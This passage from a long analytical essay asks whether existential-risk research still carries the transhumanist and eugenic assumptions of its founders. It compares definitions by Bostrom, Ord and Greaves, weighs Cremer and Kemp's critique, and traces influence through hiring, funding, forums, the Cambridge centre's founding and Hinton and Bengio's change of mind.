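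The Effective Altruism Forum post about Gebru and Torres shows how far such genealogies can go by constructing one for them. Its author assembled a rival bundle called "R9PRESENTATIONALism", an acronym for some two dozen attitudes, including existentialism, localism and being therapeutic. The bundle supposedly began with Catholic and royalist Anglican writers who were attacking Calvinists, passed through Romantic reactionaries and twentieth-century literary movements, and reached the present through the environmental activism of the 1990s.

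The first commenter asked whether the post was satire. Another found it fascinating but asked how to check whether any of it was true, and the author admitted that it needed more citations. The post fails Skinner's first condition because it offers no evidence that either critic had read any royalist Anglican writers.

The author replied that Gebru and Torres may have absorbed the tradition without being aware of it. That may be so, but Gebru and Torres say much the same about people who work on AGI and don't realise how close they are to the TESCREAL ideologies. People do inherit ideas unconsciously, but their failure to recognise an influence isn't evidence that it exists. If it were, anyone could be said to have been influenced by anyone. Whoever claims an influence has to show how the idea got from one person to the next, through books or teachers that the later person actually had.

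A reader can also guard against cherry-picking by asking for a selection rule before looking at the names. The rule might be to count every author Bostrom cites in the 2002 paper, or everything on the reading lists that research institutes give new staff. Whoever applies the rule has to accept all the intellectual ancestors it produces, and should apply it to another field as well. If it produces just as many eugenicists for economics or public health, the critic hasn't found anything peculiar to existential-risk research. If it produces far more for existential-risk research, the field's defenders need to explain the difference.

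## Comparing the founding texts with present ones

A reader can test whether a concept still contains its founders' assumptions by describing a possible future and classifying it according to texts from different years. Searching for a telltale word is quicker but less reliable. As Skinner warned, people use the same word for different ideas, and they can also keep an idea after they stop using the word.

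The transhumanist assumption to look for in existential-risk research is that humanity ought to become something more than human. A good test case is a future in which people live on Earth for a billion years, free, healthy and fairly content, with technology somewhat better than ours. Nobody redesigns the human body, moves a mind onto a computer or settles another star. Most people would probably not call this a catastrophe, but a committed transhumanist might think it a terrible waste. It also matters whether people never learn how to transform themselves or learn how and decide against it.

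### From posthumanity to technological maturity

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one where an adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His classification of the risks mentions posthumanity, although this definition does not. He called sudden extinction a "bang". In a "crunch", human life continues but humankind permanently loses the potential to develop into posthumanity. One of his examples was technical difficulties so great that "we never get there".

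By this scheme, people who never learn how to transform themselves suffer an existential disaster, even if nothing bad ever happens to them. A reader who agrees must judge that becoming posthuman is such a large part of what humans could achieve that missing it belongs in the same category as dying out. People who learn how and decline are harder to classify. If every generation is free to choose differently, nobody has permanently lost anything. But Bostrom gave the example of a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement that takes over the world and makes its rule impossible to overthrow, so he would presumably have counted an irreversible refusal as an existential disaster.

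CAPAS, a centre for apocalyptic studies in Heidelberg, reads Bostrom's definition as implying that any political tendency that blocks techno-utopian ends is an existential risk. That reading is fair if the blockage is permanent, but it leaves out how little weight he gave such cases. He thought a "crunch" of this kind was much less likely than a "bang" and advised readers not to let it "play a dominant role in our thinking".

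None of this shows in the one-sentence definitions. In the Foresight Institute notice *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, Bostrom announced the paper to nanotechnology enthusiasts, after giving an early version as a talk at one of their gatherings. He described existential risks in the notice as ways in which humankind could "go extinct or have its potential permanently destroyed". Toby Ord's definition, some two decades later, is nearly the same, but the account of what destroying humanity's potential would involve had changed.

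*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) replaced posthumanity with "technological maturity", meaning capabilities that give humanity close to the highest economic productivity and control over nature it could feasibly achieve. It also replaced the "crunch" with "permanent stagnation", in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity.

The new requirement concerned people's abilities rather than their nature. Bostrom wrote in a note that a mature civilisation doesn't have to use all its technologies, as long as it could easily develop and deploy them if it chose. So people who have this ability but decline to change themselves haven't stagnated. Their future might still be what he called a "flawed realization", in which humanity reaches mature technology but achieves only a small part of the value it could have. That depends on how much better posthuman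 lives would be. People who could have gained the ability but never do still suffer an existential catastrophe, as they did in his 2002 paper.

Bostrom wrote that the criteria for extinction and stagnation are purely descriptive. This is true of his definition of stagnation, but not of the decision to call it a catastrophe. He described existential risks as at least "crushing" in severity, which means that they cause death or permanently and drastically reduce quality of life. The contented people in the test case are no worse off than we are, and are badly off only compared with the lives that they or others might have had. A reader who calls their future a catastrophe is therefore measuring loss against the best future humanity could reach, not against the present.

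Bostrom's second argument depends less on transhumanist values. We may be confused about what is worth wanting, he wrote, so we should preserve and improve our descendants' ability to find out and act on it. This is an equally good reason to keep open the option of transforming ourselves and the option of staying as we are. But Bostrom didn't treat the two options alike, since he thought that permanently ruling out the transformation of human biology "may itself constitute an existential catastrophe".

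One extropian concern, living to see the future oneself, did fade between the two papers. In 2002 Bostrom considered, but left open, the view that a desirable posthuman world should include as many as possible of the people then alive. On that view, even a smooth transition eighty years away would be a major existential risk, unless life extension or cryonics saved most of those people in the meantime. In 2013 he called a delay of several million years "brief". The hope that had attracted many people to the extropian movement was no longer a consideration in deciding which futures counted as disasters.

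### Ord's definition

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord defined existential risks as those that "threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". A review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* lists three ways this could happen: extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can't recover, and a permanent dystopia.

The contented billion years is not obviously any of these. If people know how to transform themselves and choose not to, their descendants can still choose differently, so the potential is intact. *Are existential risks just about humanity*, a post written for the research group Convergence Analysis, treats humanity keeping its potential but not using it well as a separate question. The case is less certain if people never learn how to transform themselves. If a regime destroyed their chance of learning, they may have lost part of their potential, but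 if they just never made the discovery, it is hard to name anything that destroyed it.

A reader still has to decide what "potential" includes. Ord wanted to leave this to a "Long Reflection", a patient collective discussion humanity would hold once it had made itself reasonably safe.

Paraphrasing him loosely can also bring back a stronger assumption. *Existential catastrophe*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki last edited in March 2023, first defines such a catastrophe as an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, then explains that potential "can fail to be fully realized even if our species survives indefinitely". But potential can go unrealized without being destroyed, and a reader who relied on the second statement might conclude that people who decline to become posthuman have suffered a catastrophe.

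### More recent definitions

*Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves 2023, published in the philosophy journal *The Monist* in 2024) compares several definitions of the term. One is an event that destroys a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Greaves's examples of catastrophes without extinction are a nuclear war or pandemic that leaves a few survivors permanently at subsistence level, a permanent world dictatorship, and climate change that greatly reduces the number of people the Earth can support. They do not include a pleasant future in which people stay human.

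Under Greaves's definition, the verdict on that future depends on the reader's values. One reader might value an untransformed future at 100 units and a transformed one at 110. Missing the transformation would then lose about 9 percent of the value, which is hardly a catastrophe. Another reader might value the transformed future at 10,000 units, so missing it would lose 99 percent. Both readers are using the definition correctly. Greaves prefers a version based on expected value, meaning value weighted by probability, but the two readers would disagree in the same way under that version. She acknowledges how much depends on disputed ethics, and notes that philosophers don't even agree that early extinction would be very bad.

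Other recent texts avoid the difficulty by limiting existential risk to extinction. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review from Cambridge, cites Bostrom's 2013 definition, with its "more esoteric dystopian scenarios", but itself uses "existential risk" to mean scenarios that relate to extinction. The US Congress also used a narrow definition in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which defines an existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. RAND, a research organisation, published the official assessment under that act in 2024. Under these definitions, the contented billion years would not count as an existential catastrophe, regardless of what people could have become.

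| Definition | People never learn how to transform themselves | People learn how and decline | Value judgement a reader needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2002 | Catastrophe | Catastrophe if nobody can reverse the decision | Missing posthumanity is comparable to dying out |
| Bostrom, 2013 | Catastrophe, if they could have learned | Catastrophe if it permanently wastes most of the achievable value | Losses count from the best feasible future |
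| Ord, 2020 | Only if something destroyed their chance | No | What humanity's potential includes |
| Greaves, 2023 | Depends on the value lost | Depends on the value lost | How much better a transformed future would be |
| US law, 2022, and the Cambridge review, 2025 | No | No | Extinction would be bad |

The assumption that humanity must transform itself is weaker in the later definitions, but different people wrote them for different purposes. Bostrom is the only author here with two entries, and his judgment of people who never learn how to transform themselves hardly changed between them.

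A milder assumption, that the survival of our species isn't what matters, has lasted better. Bostrom used "humanity" to mean all intelligent life that originates on Earth. Ord's "humanity" includes any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to. Greaves thinks it need not be a catastrophe if another kind of being replaced *Homo sapiens*, provided the replacements had the intelligence and sentience that make humans special. All three would accept a future in which everyone gradually became posthuman, while a literal reader of the American law might have to call it extinction.

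Critics could fairly describe this as a transhumanist assumption still in the concept. But it permits people to transform themselves without requiring them to, and Greaves gives a reason for it that has nothing to do with transhumanism. Anyone who thinks that pain matters equally in a dog and a child with the same capacity to feel it already believes that species membership isn't what counts.

### The entry on dysgenic pressures

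"Dysgenic" is the eugenicists' word for anything that lowers the hereditary quality of a population. Bostrom put it in quotation marks when he listed it among the possible causes of a crunch. In Truthdig, Torres quoted only Bostrom's first paragraph on the subject, about a less brainy but more fertile species.

Bostrom's entry had three more paragraphs, all giving reasons to worry less. He wrote that IQ scores had risen dramatically over the past century, although it was unsettled whether people had really become more capable. He also wrote that genetic engineering would soon let parents choose genes that correlate with intellectual capacity, health and long life, and that natural evolution in humans is so slow that other developments would make the issue irrelevant first.

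Torres should have mentioned these paragraphs, because readers who see only the first one will think Bostrom was sounding an alarm. But they don't clear Bostrom completely. One of his reassurances relies on letting parents choose genes for intelligence, which Torres calls liberal eugenics and objects to. Bostrom also never disputes that civilisation might suffer if less gifted people went on having more children for long enough, and says only that there won't be time for that to happen.

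Six years later, Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* had chapters on asteroids, supervolcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war, artificial intelligence, nanotechnology and totalitarianism, among other dangers, but none on dysgenic pressure. The idea could still appear within a chapter, so a careful critic would read the one by the biologist Christopher Wills on evolution and the future of humanity before saying that the subject had disappeared.

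Ord's table of risks for the next hundred years has no entry for dysgenic pressure either, though its rows for "other" and "unforeseen" risks from human activity could cover almost anything. RAND's assessment deals with asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and artificial intelligence.

In a note on why civilisation might never recover from a collapse, Bostrom's 2013 paper mentions the possibility that "the human gene pool irreversibly degenerates". This could be a shorter version of the old entry, or it could refer to inbreeding among a few thousand survivors, a standard worry about any small animal population. The note mentions neither intelligence nor who has more children, so a critic would need other evidence to show that it is the same idea.

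These lists are good evidence against the claim that the concept of existential risk, as researchers ordinarily use it, still includes a fear of the wrong people breeding. Someone who used Ord's table or RAND's assessment to decide what to study would have no reason to look at birth rates by IQ.

The lists are much weaker evidence about what their authors believe. Bostrom's argument about timescales is reason enough to leave dysgenic pressure off a list of urgent dangers, and a person could accept it while still believing everything in his first paragraph. He also remained interested in heredity and intelligence, and still counted heredity among possible remedies after it no longer appeared on the main lists of dangers. In 2013 he named "biological cognitive enhancement" as one of many things that might help society to recognise important truths, and the next year he and Carl Shulman published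 a paper on choosing embryos for intelligence. A critic who wants to know what the field has kept from eugenics would learn more by asking why Bostrom thought intelligence so important than by searching for the word "dysgenic".

### The techno-utopian approach

The best-known critique of the concept's present content came from inside the field. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Cremer and Luke Kemp argued that one set of values had shaped how researchers define and study existential risk. Cremer, who later reported the PELTIV score, was then at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, and Kemp was at the Cambridge centre. They published a version of the paper as a book chapter in 2024.

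In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) call this set of values the "techno-utopian approach" and find three beliefs in it. The first, from transhumanism, is that posthuman lives could be much better than ours. The second, total utilitarianism, is that we should maximise total well-being, no matter who has it or when they live. The third, strong longtermism as they describe it, is that in some situations we may have to choose whatever will have the best effects on the far future. Together, these beliefs imply that failing to reach a huge posthuman civilisation would be a disaster, and that we have an overwhelming duty to prevent that failure.

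They offer the approach as an ideal type, like capitalism, and accept that individual authors vary. It fits Bostrom's 2013 paper closely. They also apply it to popular books such as *The Precipice*, but they have to argue for this because the fit is looser.

One of Cremer and Kemp's objections is that few people hold these beliefs. In one survey they cite, under a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, which includes utilitarianism. A 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association received 760 responses, 90 percent of them from men. Cremer and Kemp also doubt that many people would put extinction in a nuclear war in the same category as humanity living sustainably for a billion years without much new technology. They argue that it is risky for a field that speaks for all humanity, and advises governments, to rely on a single unusual outlook when nobody knows which moral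 theory is right. They don't claim that the beliefs are false because they are uncommon.

They attribute this equation to the "original" definition, which they describe as a failure to reach technological maturity. That phrase comes from Bostrom's later 2013 paper, but the mistake makes little difference because his 2002 classification was more openly transhumanist.

Their criticism of Ord is more interesting, because his definition avoids most of Bostrom's commitments. They point out that he calls a permanent return to life without agriculture an existential catastrophe without explaining why, and that he writes admiringly about transhumanism and settling space in his last chapter. Someone who mainly values freedom, virtue or equality might not see a future without industry as a disaster. They conclude that abstract wording can hide, sometimes even from the researcher who uses it, values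 that Bostrom at least stated openly.

Cremer and Kemp also find something circular in Ord's plan. He wants humanity to make its potential safe first and work out what that potential is afterwards, but they argue that we can't tell whether something is safe until we know what it is. The objection is only partly convincing. Someone who hasn't decided where to travel can still know that losing her passport would be a problem, and Cremer and Kemp accept that an asteroid strike would rule out many futures that people might want. The objection is much stronger against policies that protect some futures by closing off others. A world government with the power to ban dangerous technologies might prevent extinction but also make a dictatorship permanent, and nobody can weigh those outcomes without deciding what they value.

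Cremer and Kemp's remedy is to separate questions that the usual definitions combine. Scientists can study how likely a catastrophe is, and how it might lead to extinction, without agreeing on how bad extinction would be or which societies are worth having. The 2025 Cambridge review and the American law partly do this by limiting "existential risk" to extinction, though they may not have got the idea from Cremer and Kemp.

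### The replies

Some early readers of the paper denied that a techno-utopian approach existed, or that it dominated the field. Bostrom's papers of 2002 and 2013 make it hard to maintain that the approach didn't exist. Whether it dominated depends on how many researchers rely on those papers and for what. Cremer and Kemp report that other researchers had cited the two papers 1,046 times in total, but people cite a definition for many reasons, including to say that they will use a narrower one, as in the Cambridge review.

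Other defenders saw nothing wrong with an unrepresentative field. People with different values care about different things, so it may suit everyone if longtermists have more than their share of influence over a small subject they care about intensely, while others run hospitals, schools and everything else. This seems reasonable as long as longtermists only write papers, but less so once they recommend policies that everyone would have to live under. Cremer and Kemp give the example of a later Bostrom paper about extreme surveillance as a protection against dangerous inventions. Defenders can reply that a democracy would consult many other people before adopting such a policy. That is usually true, but it is a reason to trust democracies rather than the field's definitions.

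A related reply is that ordinary politics is itself undemocratic towards future people, who can't vote. If they matter as much as we do, a field that gives them extra attention partly makes up for this. Whether the reply works depends on whether longtermism is true, which Cremer and Kemp try to leave open. Perhaps nobody can decide how much influence a moral view should have without asking how likely it is to be right. But the reply doesn't answer their point about definitions, because even a convinced longtermist should want to know when a colleague's risk estimate includes the colleague's opinion of posthumans.

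This critique doesn't depend on the field's history. A reader who had never heard of Bostrom or the extropians could still find the three beliefs in his 2013 paper and ask whether they belong there. Cremer and Kemp do remark that the approach resembles the "Californian Ideology" that two critics described in 1995, but their chapter's main objections would be just as strong without that comparison.

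Knowing the history also helps readers interpret the vague word "potential", because someone who knows the 2002 classification will check whether an author uses it to mean posthumanity. The history shows, too, that the field had alternatives. Sagan and Parfit made their case without posthumans, so researchers can ask whether they still want the transhumanist addition. But a reader who knows the history may see posthumans in every later use of "potential", even when the author means something else.

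### When a word disappears

Authors may drop a word because they have changed their minds or because it sounds bad, and eugenicists themselves renamed their societies and journals while keeping many of the same aims. The *Global Catastrophic Risks* volume shows how easily a reader could draw the wrong conclusion from a change in language. According to *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*, the editors loosely defined such risks as those that might do serious damage to human well-being on a global scale, which would include ten million deaths but not ten thousand. The contented billion years isn't a catastrophe in this sense because it does no damage to anyone's well-being. A reader who stopped in 2008 might have concluded that Bostrom no longer cared whether people became posthuman. But he was editing a book about a wider category of disasters, and five years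 later he said that ruling out the transformation might be a catastrophe.

A missing word is weak evidence that an author's views have changed, because an author who had only become more careful would probably drop it too. Suppose 90 of every 100 authors who had changed their minds would drop an embarrassing word, as would 80 of every 100 who had only become more careful. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.1, which is almost no evidence. If 20 of the first hundred and 2 of the second would publish a retraction explaining what they had got wrong, a retraction would have a ratio of 10. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why Yudkowsky's public retraction in 2008 is better evidence of a real change than revised definitions are.

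Timing also matters, because an author who drops an idea before anyone complains is less likely to be doing so for appearances. Dysgenic pressure had no chapter of its own in 2008, fifteen years before Bostrom's old email became a scandal. But the word "dysgenic" had already been disreputable for decades, so the omission helps his defenders only a little. Private letters or talks to sympathetic audiences from the same years would be more useful, because an author who has changed only the presentation has less reason to maintain it among friends.

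Checking whether an author's recommendations have changed can also help, although people can reach the same recommendation from different values. Cremer and Kemp point out that Ord considers AI the largest risk of the coming century but recommends research on making it safe instead of delaying or stopping it. They take this as a sign that he either believes nobody can stop the technology (technological determinism) or wants to have it. Neither would show that he thinks people must become posthuman. Wanting to stop the technology does not show that an author has given up the founding texts' hopes either, since Yudkowsky wants to stop it and still hopes that humanity will reach the stars.

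The most useful evidence would be a judgement that makes sense only if the author still holds the old assumption. Most of the authors are alive, so a critic could describe the contented billion years to them and ask whether that would be an existential catastrophe. The authors might choose their answers carefully, but any who said no would have to explain what was wrong with the 2002 and 2013 definitions.

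## Following people, money and training

An assumption can survive in a field long after people stop stating it, if those who hold it choose who joins. Suppose an institute's founders hire only people who find a certain argument obvious. Twenty years later, the staff may never mention the argument, because none of them has met a colleague who doubts it. A reader who only compared old definitions with new ones would not notice that the staff still accept it.

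To show that the extropians still influence existential-risk research through people, money or training, a critic has to identify a channel and show what passed through it. The existence of a channel isn't enough, because every field hires, funds and trains people. Heart surgeons, for example, do a lot to shape the next generation of heart surgeons.

### How founders keep shaping a field

Hiring is the most direct channel. Founders choose the first staff, who choose the next, and at each step people may prefer candidates who reason as they do. A researcher testing for this preference would need records of the people an institute turned down, because staff might all think alike only because the applicants did. Economists who study discrimination send employers pairs of invented CVs that differ in one detail. The same method would work here, with one candidate who ran an effective altruist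 student group and another who ran a debating society. The PELTIV score shows that one organisation tried ranking people partly by the cause they worked on, but it doesn't show whom the organisation hired or rejected as a result.

Donors can shape a field without hiring anyone. According to *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, philanthropists who worry about extreme risks from AI focus unusually heavily on technical rather than social problems. They may have inherited this focus from founders who were programmers, or they may think technical work does more good. Examining rejected applications would help settle which explanation is right, as would comparing what the same researchers published before and after a grant.

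The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX created something close to a natural experiment. FTX's Future Fund committed large sums to longtermist projects in 2022, but by the end of that year FTX was bankrupt and the fund was gone. If money was all that kept the recipients interested, many should have returned to their old subjects. Anyone could check this by following their publications.

Funders can also pay people to disagree with them. Open Philanthropy, for years the field's largest funder, ran a contest for essays that might change its views on AI and received 135 submissions. It gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament on existential risk, saying that it wanted challenges to the worldview behind its AI grants. This is some evidence that the funder wanted to hear opinions other than its own. But the institute was hardly an outsider, since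 Open Philanthropy had already recommended $6.3 million in grants to it. A grant that the funder made or refused because a critic had changed its mind would be better evidence that it was open to disagreement.

Reading lists also spread the field's ideas, but more slowly. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, a post by someone sympathetic to the field, warns that people in reading groups may skim the texts and leave believing the conclusions without understanding the arguments. An organiser could test for this by asking members, before and after the course, how likely they think a catastrophe is and what the best objection to the idea is. If members came to think a catastrophe was more likely but got no better at stating the objection, the group would be passing on a belief without the reasons for it.

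An online forum's rules affect which posts newcomers see. *From Paperclips to Bombs* describes how LessWrong's moderators review every newcomer's first contribution by hand, and how votes from users with more "karma", a score for past contributions, count for more. Early members who agreed with one another could therefore keep a lasting influence over which posts do well. The same rules keep out spam and lazy arguments, so their existence is weak evidence of bias. A researcher could ask outside experts to find pairs of equally well-argued posts, one for and one against a view common on the site, and compare their scores.

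Finally, recruits select themselves. Suppose that 10 percent of computer science students already think AI could wipe out humanity, and that they are nine times as likely as the others to apply for a job in AI safety. If 90 of the 100 believers in a group of 1,000 students apply, 90 of the 900 others will too, and half the applicants will be believers before anyone has tried to persuade them. Researchers couldn't distinguish this from indoctrination by surveying the staff. They would have to survey people before they joined and again some years later, including those who had left.

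Recruiters can make the effect stronger. *Now What*, a post on building the field, describes a common argument, which it calls a "pyramid scheme argument", that anyone who brings in two people like themselves has doubled their impact. The likeness matters because friends tend to share opinions that have nothing to do with the job. In a survey quoted in *From Paperclips to Bombs*, 63.9 percent of LessWrong members favoured consequentialist ethics, compared with under a quarter of philosophers in the survey Cremer and Kemp cite.

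That difference is large, but either selection or the site's founders could explain all of it. Many LessWrong members also have nothing to do with existential-risk research.

### Ahmed and colleagues' study

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues examined several of these channels in *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (*First Monday*, 2024). They asked how people who work on AI safety develop and maintain a community through their social, intellectual and organisational practices. They call it an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. They argue that its central ideas come from effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk.

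The paper maps the origins of those ideas and then analyses four activities through which members develop them and pass them on: forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. It finds that each activity reinforces the others. The introduction describes a hypothetical undergraduate who reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* with a student group, follows the forums, and takes a job building language models at a technology company. In her spare time she reads safety papers that other members have posted to the same forums. The paper argues that members like her take the community's ideas with them into jobs across industry, universities and policy organisations.

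The student is hypothetical, though Ahmed and colleagues say her path closely resembles a real one. To find out how common that path is, someone would need to ask a random sample of people who work on AI safety how they got there. Ahmed and colleagues instead set out to describe one community in detail, and deliberately left parallel communities largely aside. Their study can show that the channels exist, but not how many people entered through them, or whether researchers in climate science, for example, are any less close-knit.

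In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Hendrix (2024) interviewed Ahmed about the work. Ahmed said she and her colleagues began it in 2022 because Bankman-Fried's money looked likely to strengthen an already tight-knit community. Some computer science professors took Future Fund grants to get a semester off teaching, and saw them as no different from other grants. She also kept meeting people in effective altruist clothing who told her they didn't agree with all the ideas but liked the community.

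These people don't fit a simple story of inherited ideas. As far as the professors knew, they accepted only the money, and the people in the T-shirts were aware of which ideas they rejected. Either group might still have absorbed something. A professor who is paid to spend a semester on one problem will probably find it more important afterwards, whoever funded the work.

Ahmed also told Hendrix that she and some colleagues had seen forum users advise one another to leave out or play down a project's link to effective altruism. If the practice is common, a project that never mentions the movement may still have come from it, so a careful critic has to check grant records and past employers. But the critic should decide in advance what would count as having no link, because if she treats open ties as influence and missing ties as concealment, no evidence could count against her claim.

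How Ahmed and colleagues define the community affects what they could find. They describe AI safety practitioners as generally interested in preventing catastrophic long-term events, and *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) quotes this description as an example of defining the whole field by catastrophe. An engineer who stops delivery robots from hitting pedestrians would also say that she works on AI safety. A researcher who selects a community partly for its members' concern about catastrophe can't then treat that concern as a finding about everyone who works on safety.

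The paper appeared in the same special issue as Gebru and Torres's paper, and Jenna Burrell, one of the editors, told Hendrix that the contributors had reviewed one another's work. Her co-editor Jacob Metcalf said that many of the papers had struggled to get published, and that earlier reviewers had complained that they generalised about people. He thinks those reviewers were reluctant to see anyone criticise the powerful, and he may be right. But reviewers who share an author's suspicions are less likely to ask for the comparison group that would test those suspicions.

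Critics and insiders largely agree about where AI safety came from, but disagree about whether its founders passed on anything objectionable. Torres told Hendrix that the field emerged directly from the TESCREAL movement. *What were mistakes of AI Safety field-building?* (2025), a friendly LessWrong post, says it emerged from the rationalist and effective altruist communities, and that those communities have done a pretty good job.

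### Counting papers and co-authors

Later researchers have tried to measure how closed the field is. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller used keywords and a language model to search over 100,000 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found 6,442 papers on AI safety or on AI ethics, which mostly concerns present harms such as biased software. Their analysis of co-authorship found that about 83 percent of collaborations stayed within one of the two groups.

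Safety researchers did 73.5 percent of their collaborating with one another, and ethics researchers did 68.2 percent, so the two camps were about equally inward-looking. If the extropians' influence has kept safety researchers apart, something else must have had nearly the same effect on their critics in ethics. Specialists in any field tend to write with one another, which could explain both figures.

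Roytburg and Miller also report that the connection between the two camps depends on a handful of people. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58 percent of the shortest co-author chains between someone in safety and someone in ethics. But the figure was still 52.9 percent when they randomly shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" among the same authors, so most of the concentration comes from the way scientists collaborate in general. Their better evidence of separation is the share of cross-camp pairs of researchers that a chain of five or fewer collaborations would connect. That share was 16.9 percent, against 21.5 percent with shuffled labels, a real but not enormous gap. Just over half of the authors with two or more papers had used the vocabulary of both camps.

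None of these numbers concerns the founders. The study leaves out forum posts, preprints and everything before 2020, so it misses most of Yudkowsky's writing. A closed community would find it easier to preserve an assumption, whether old or new.

*The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) provides better evidence of this kind by tracing references and acknowledgements in a small neighbouring field, which asks whether AI systems could deserve moral consideration. In a 2011 essay by Brian Tomasik, six of the seven references were to people associated with transhumanism or effective altruism, as were both people he thanked. That is good evidence about where Tomasik got his material. But a keyword search found the phrase "effective altruism" in only seven works, or 2.6 percent, so the pattern in his essay may not hold across the surrounding literature. Researchers could trace references and acknowledgements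 in existential-risk research too, starting with the papers that new staff read in their first year.

It would also help to know how often researchers in the field check one another's results, since inherited mistakes last longer when nobody looks for them. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a pilot study of ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break the result, although nine discussed their own limitations seriously. The sample is very small, and Navaie was the only coder. The confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a check extends to about 28 percent. Without the same count for ordinary machine-learning papers, a reader can't tell whether alignment researchers are more trusting than other machine-learning researchers.

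### The founding of the Cambridge centre

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge shows how one institution can bring together ideas from several sources. Huw Price, the philosopher among its three founders, described its beginnings in the *New York Times* in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* (Price, 2013). In 2011 he shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Jaan Tallinn, who thought he was as likely to die in an accident involving artificial intelligence as from cancer or heart disease. Price had heard of such worries but had never met anyone in the software business who took them so seriously.

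Price was on his way to a new post at Cambridge, where he already knew the astronomer Martin Rees. Rees had been warning for years about dangerous technology, especially biotechnology. Price thought he could bring Rees and Tallinn together, along with their circles, and took Tallinn to dinner at Trinity College.

One of these routes leads back to the extropian list. Tallinn has said in interviews that he became worried about AI in 2009 after reading Yudkowsky, who had been a regular on the list ten years earlier. He also gave the centre some of its first funding. Rees's concern about biotechnology doesn't depend on that route, since he published *Our Final Century* long before Price's taxi ride. Price credited the idea of runaway machine intelligence to I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing. Good wrote about it in the 1960s, so singularitarians and Cambridge philosophers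 could both have got it from him.

Tallinn mostly gave Price a sense that the subject was urgent. Price wrote that he hadn't yet seen a strong case for being as pessimistic as Tallinn was that day. His own argument for concern was that our success depends on our intelligence, which is a product of biological accidents such as the width of the birth canal. Machines don't have those limits, so they may one day control our surroundings better than we do, and nobody has shown that we would fare well if they did.

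Price also defined existential risks differently from Bostrom, roughly as catastrophic risks to our species that are "our fault" because they come from human technology. He left out asteroids, which Bostrom had included, and said nothing about lost potential. So, at least in 2013, Price had not brought the posthuman half of Bostrom's concept to the Cambridge centre along with the name. Not everyone he was recruiting shared Tallinn's worry about AI. A Cambridge zoologist told Price that designer bacteria were the real danger and that AI seemed far-fetched by comparison.

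The founders gave the subject the respectability it had lacked. Price (2022), in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, recalls telling Rees that some of the issues they wanted to study were thought "a bit flakey". Rees agreed, and said this was why the project mattered. They decided the centre could act as a "reputational counterweight", using Cambridge's good name and their own to move neglected risks away from the fringe. In 2015 they won a grant from the Templeton World Charity Foundation that included a project on reputation in science.

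The founders of Cambridge's centre lent their reputation to the idea of AI risk so that somebody would look into it. This is sensible if experts are ignoring real dangers out of embarrassment, but it makes Cambridge's endorsement harder to interpret, because an outsider may suppose that sceptical professors had already examined the idea and found it convincing. Price said that the centre would also help to identify risks that people could safely ignore. A reader could test this by checking which risks the centre has examined and then dropped.

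The centre, known as CSER, soon had links to effective altruism as well. In February 2014 it put on a public lecture by its three founders with two student groups, the Cambridge branches of 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, and Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity. According to the university's submission to the REF, Britain's official assessment of research, the centre's staff also advised new research centres and philanthropic funders. So a student might have first heard about existential risk in 2014 from an astronomer, at an event that effective altruists helped to organise, presented by a centre that a reader of Yudkowsky's essays had helped to fund.

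### Hinton, Bengio and the test of separate routes

If people outside the founders' circle reached the same worry independently, the worry doesn't depend on the circle, and their agreement counts for more than a repetition of the founders' view. It was certainly possible to reach it without them. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960, before Max More was born, that as machines became more efficient, the catastrophe of their dominance came "nearer and nearer".

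The best-known recent converts are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for work on neural networks, the technique behind modern AI. In May 2023 Hinton left Google and told the *New York Times* that he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. He told *MIT Technology Review* that week that he had changed his mind because thousands of copies of a digital model can learn different things and instantly share them, which brains can't do, and because he had come to suspect that such models learn better than we do.

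In an essay on his website that August, Bengio wrote that for most of his career he had ignored the possible misuse of his research because the results seemed so far from human abilities. He also wrote that he had paid too little attention to the danger of losing control of superhuman machines. He had since cut his estimate of when human-level AI would arrive from "decades to centuries" to between five and twenty years, with 90 percent confidence.

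Hinton and Bengio had both heard the arguments before. A 2015 *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom described him talking to Hinton, who did not expect such a machine before 2070 and said he continued his research because the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". Bengio had spoken at a 2017 conference at Asilomar organised by the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had co-founded. Several thousand AI researchers signed the principles that came out of that conference. The institute had earlier organised a meeting in Puerto Rico, which *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) calls a landmark.

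So both men met the community's ideas years before they became alarmed. If contact with the community were enough, they should have changed their minds around 2015 or 2017. Instead, they changed their minds after language models suddenly improved, as we would expect if that improvement had persuaded them. But the timing isn't decisive, because journalists and politicians also began giving the community far more attention in the same few months. Neither explanation easily accounts for LeCun, who also went to Asilomar, knew the technology as well as anyone, and remained unpersuaded.

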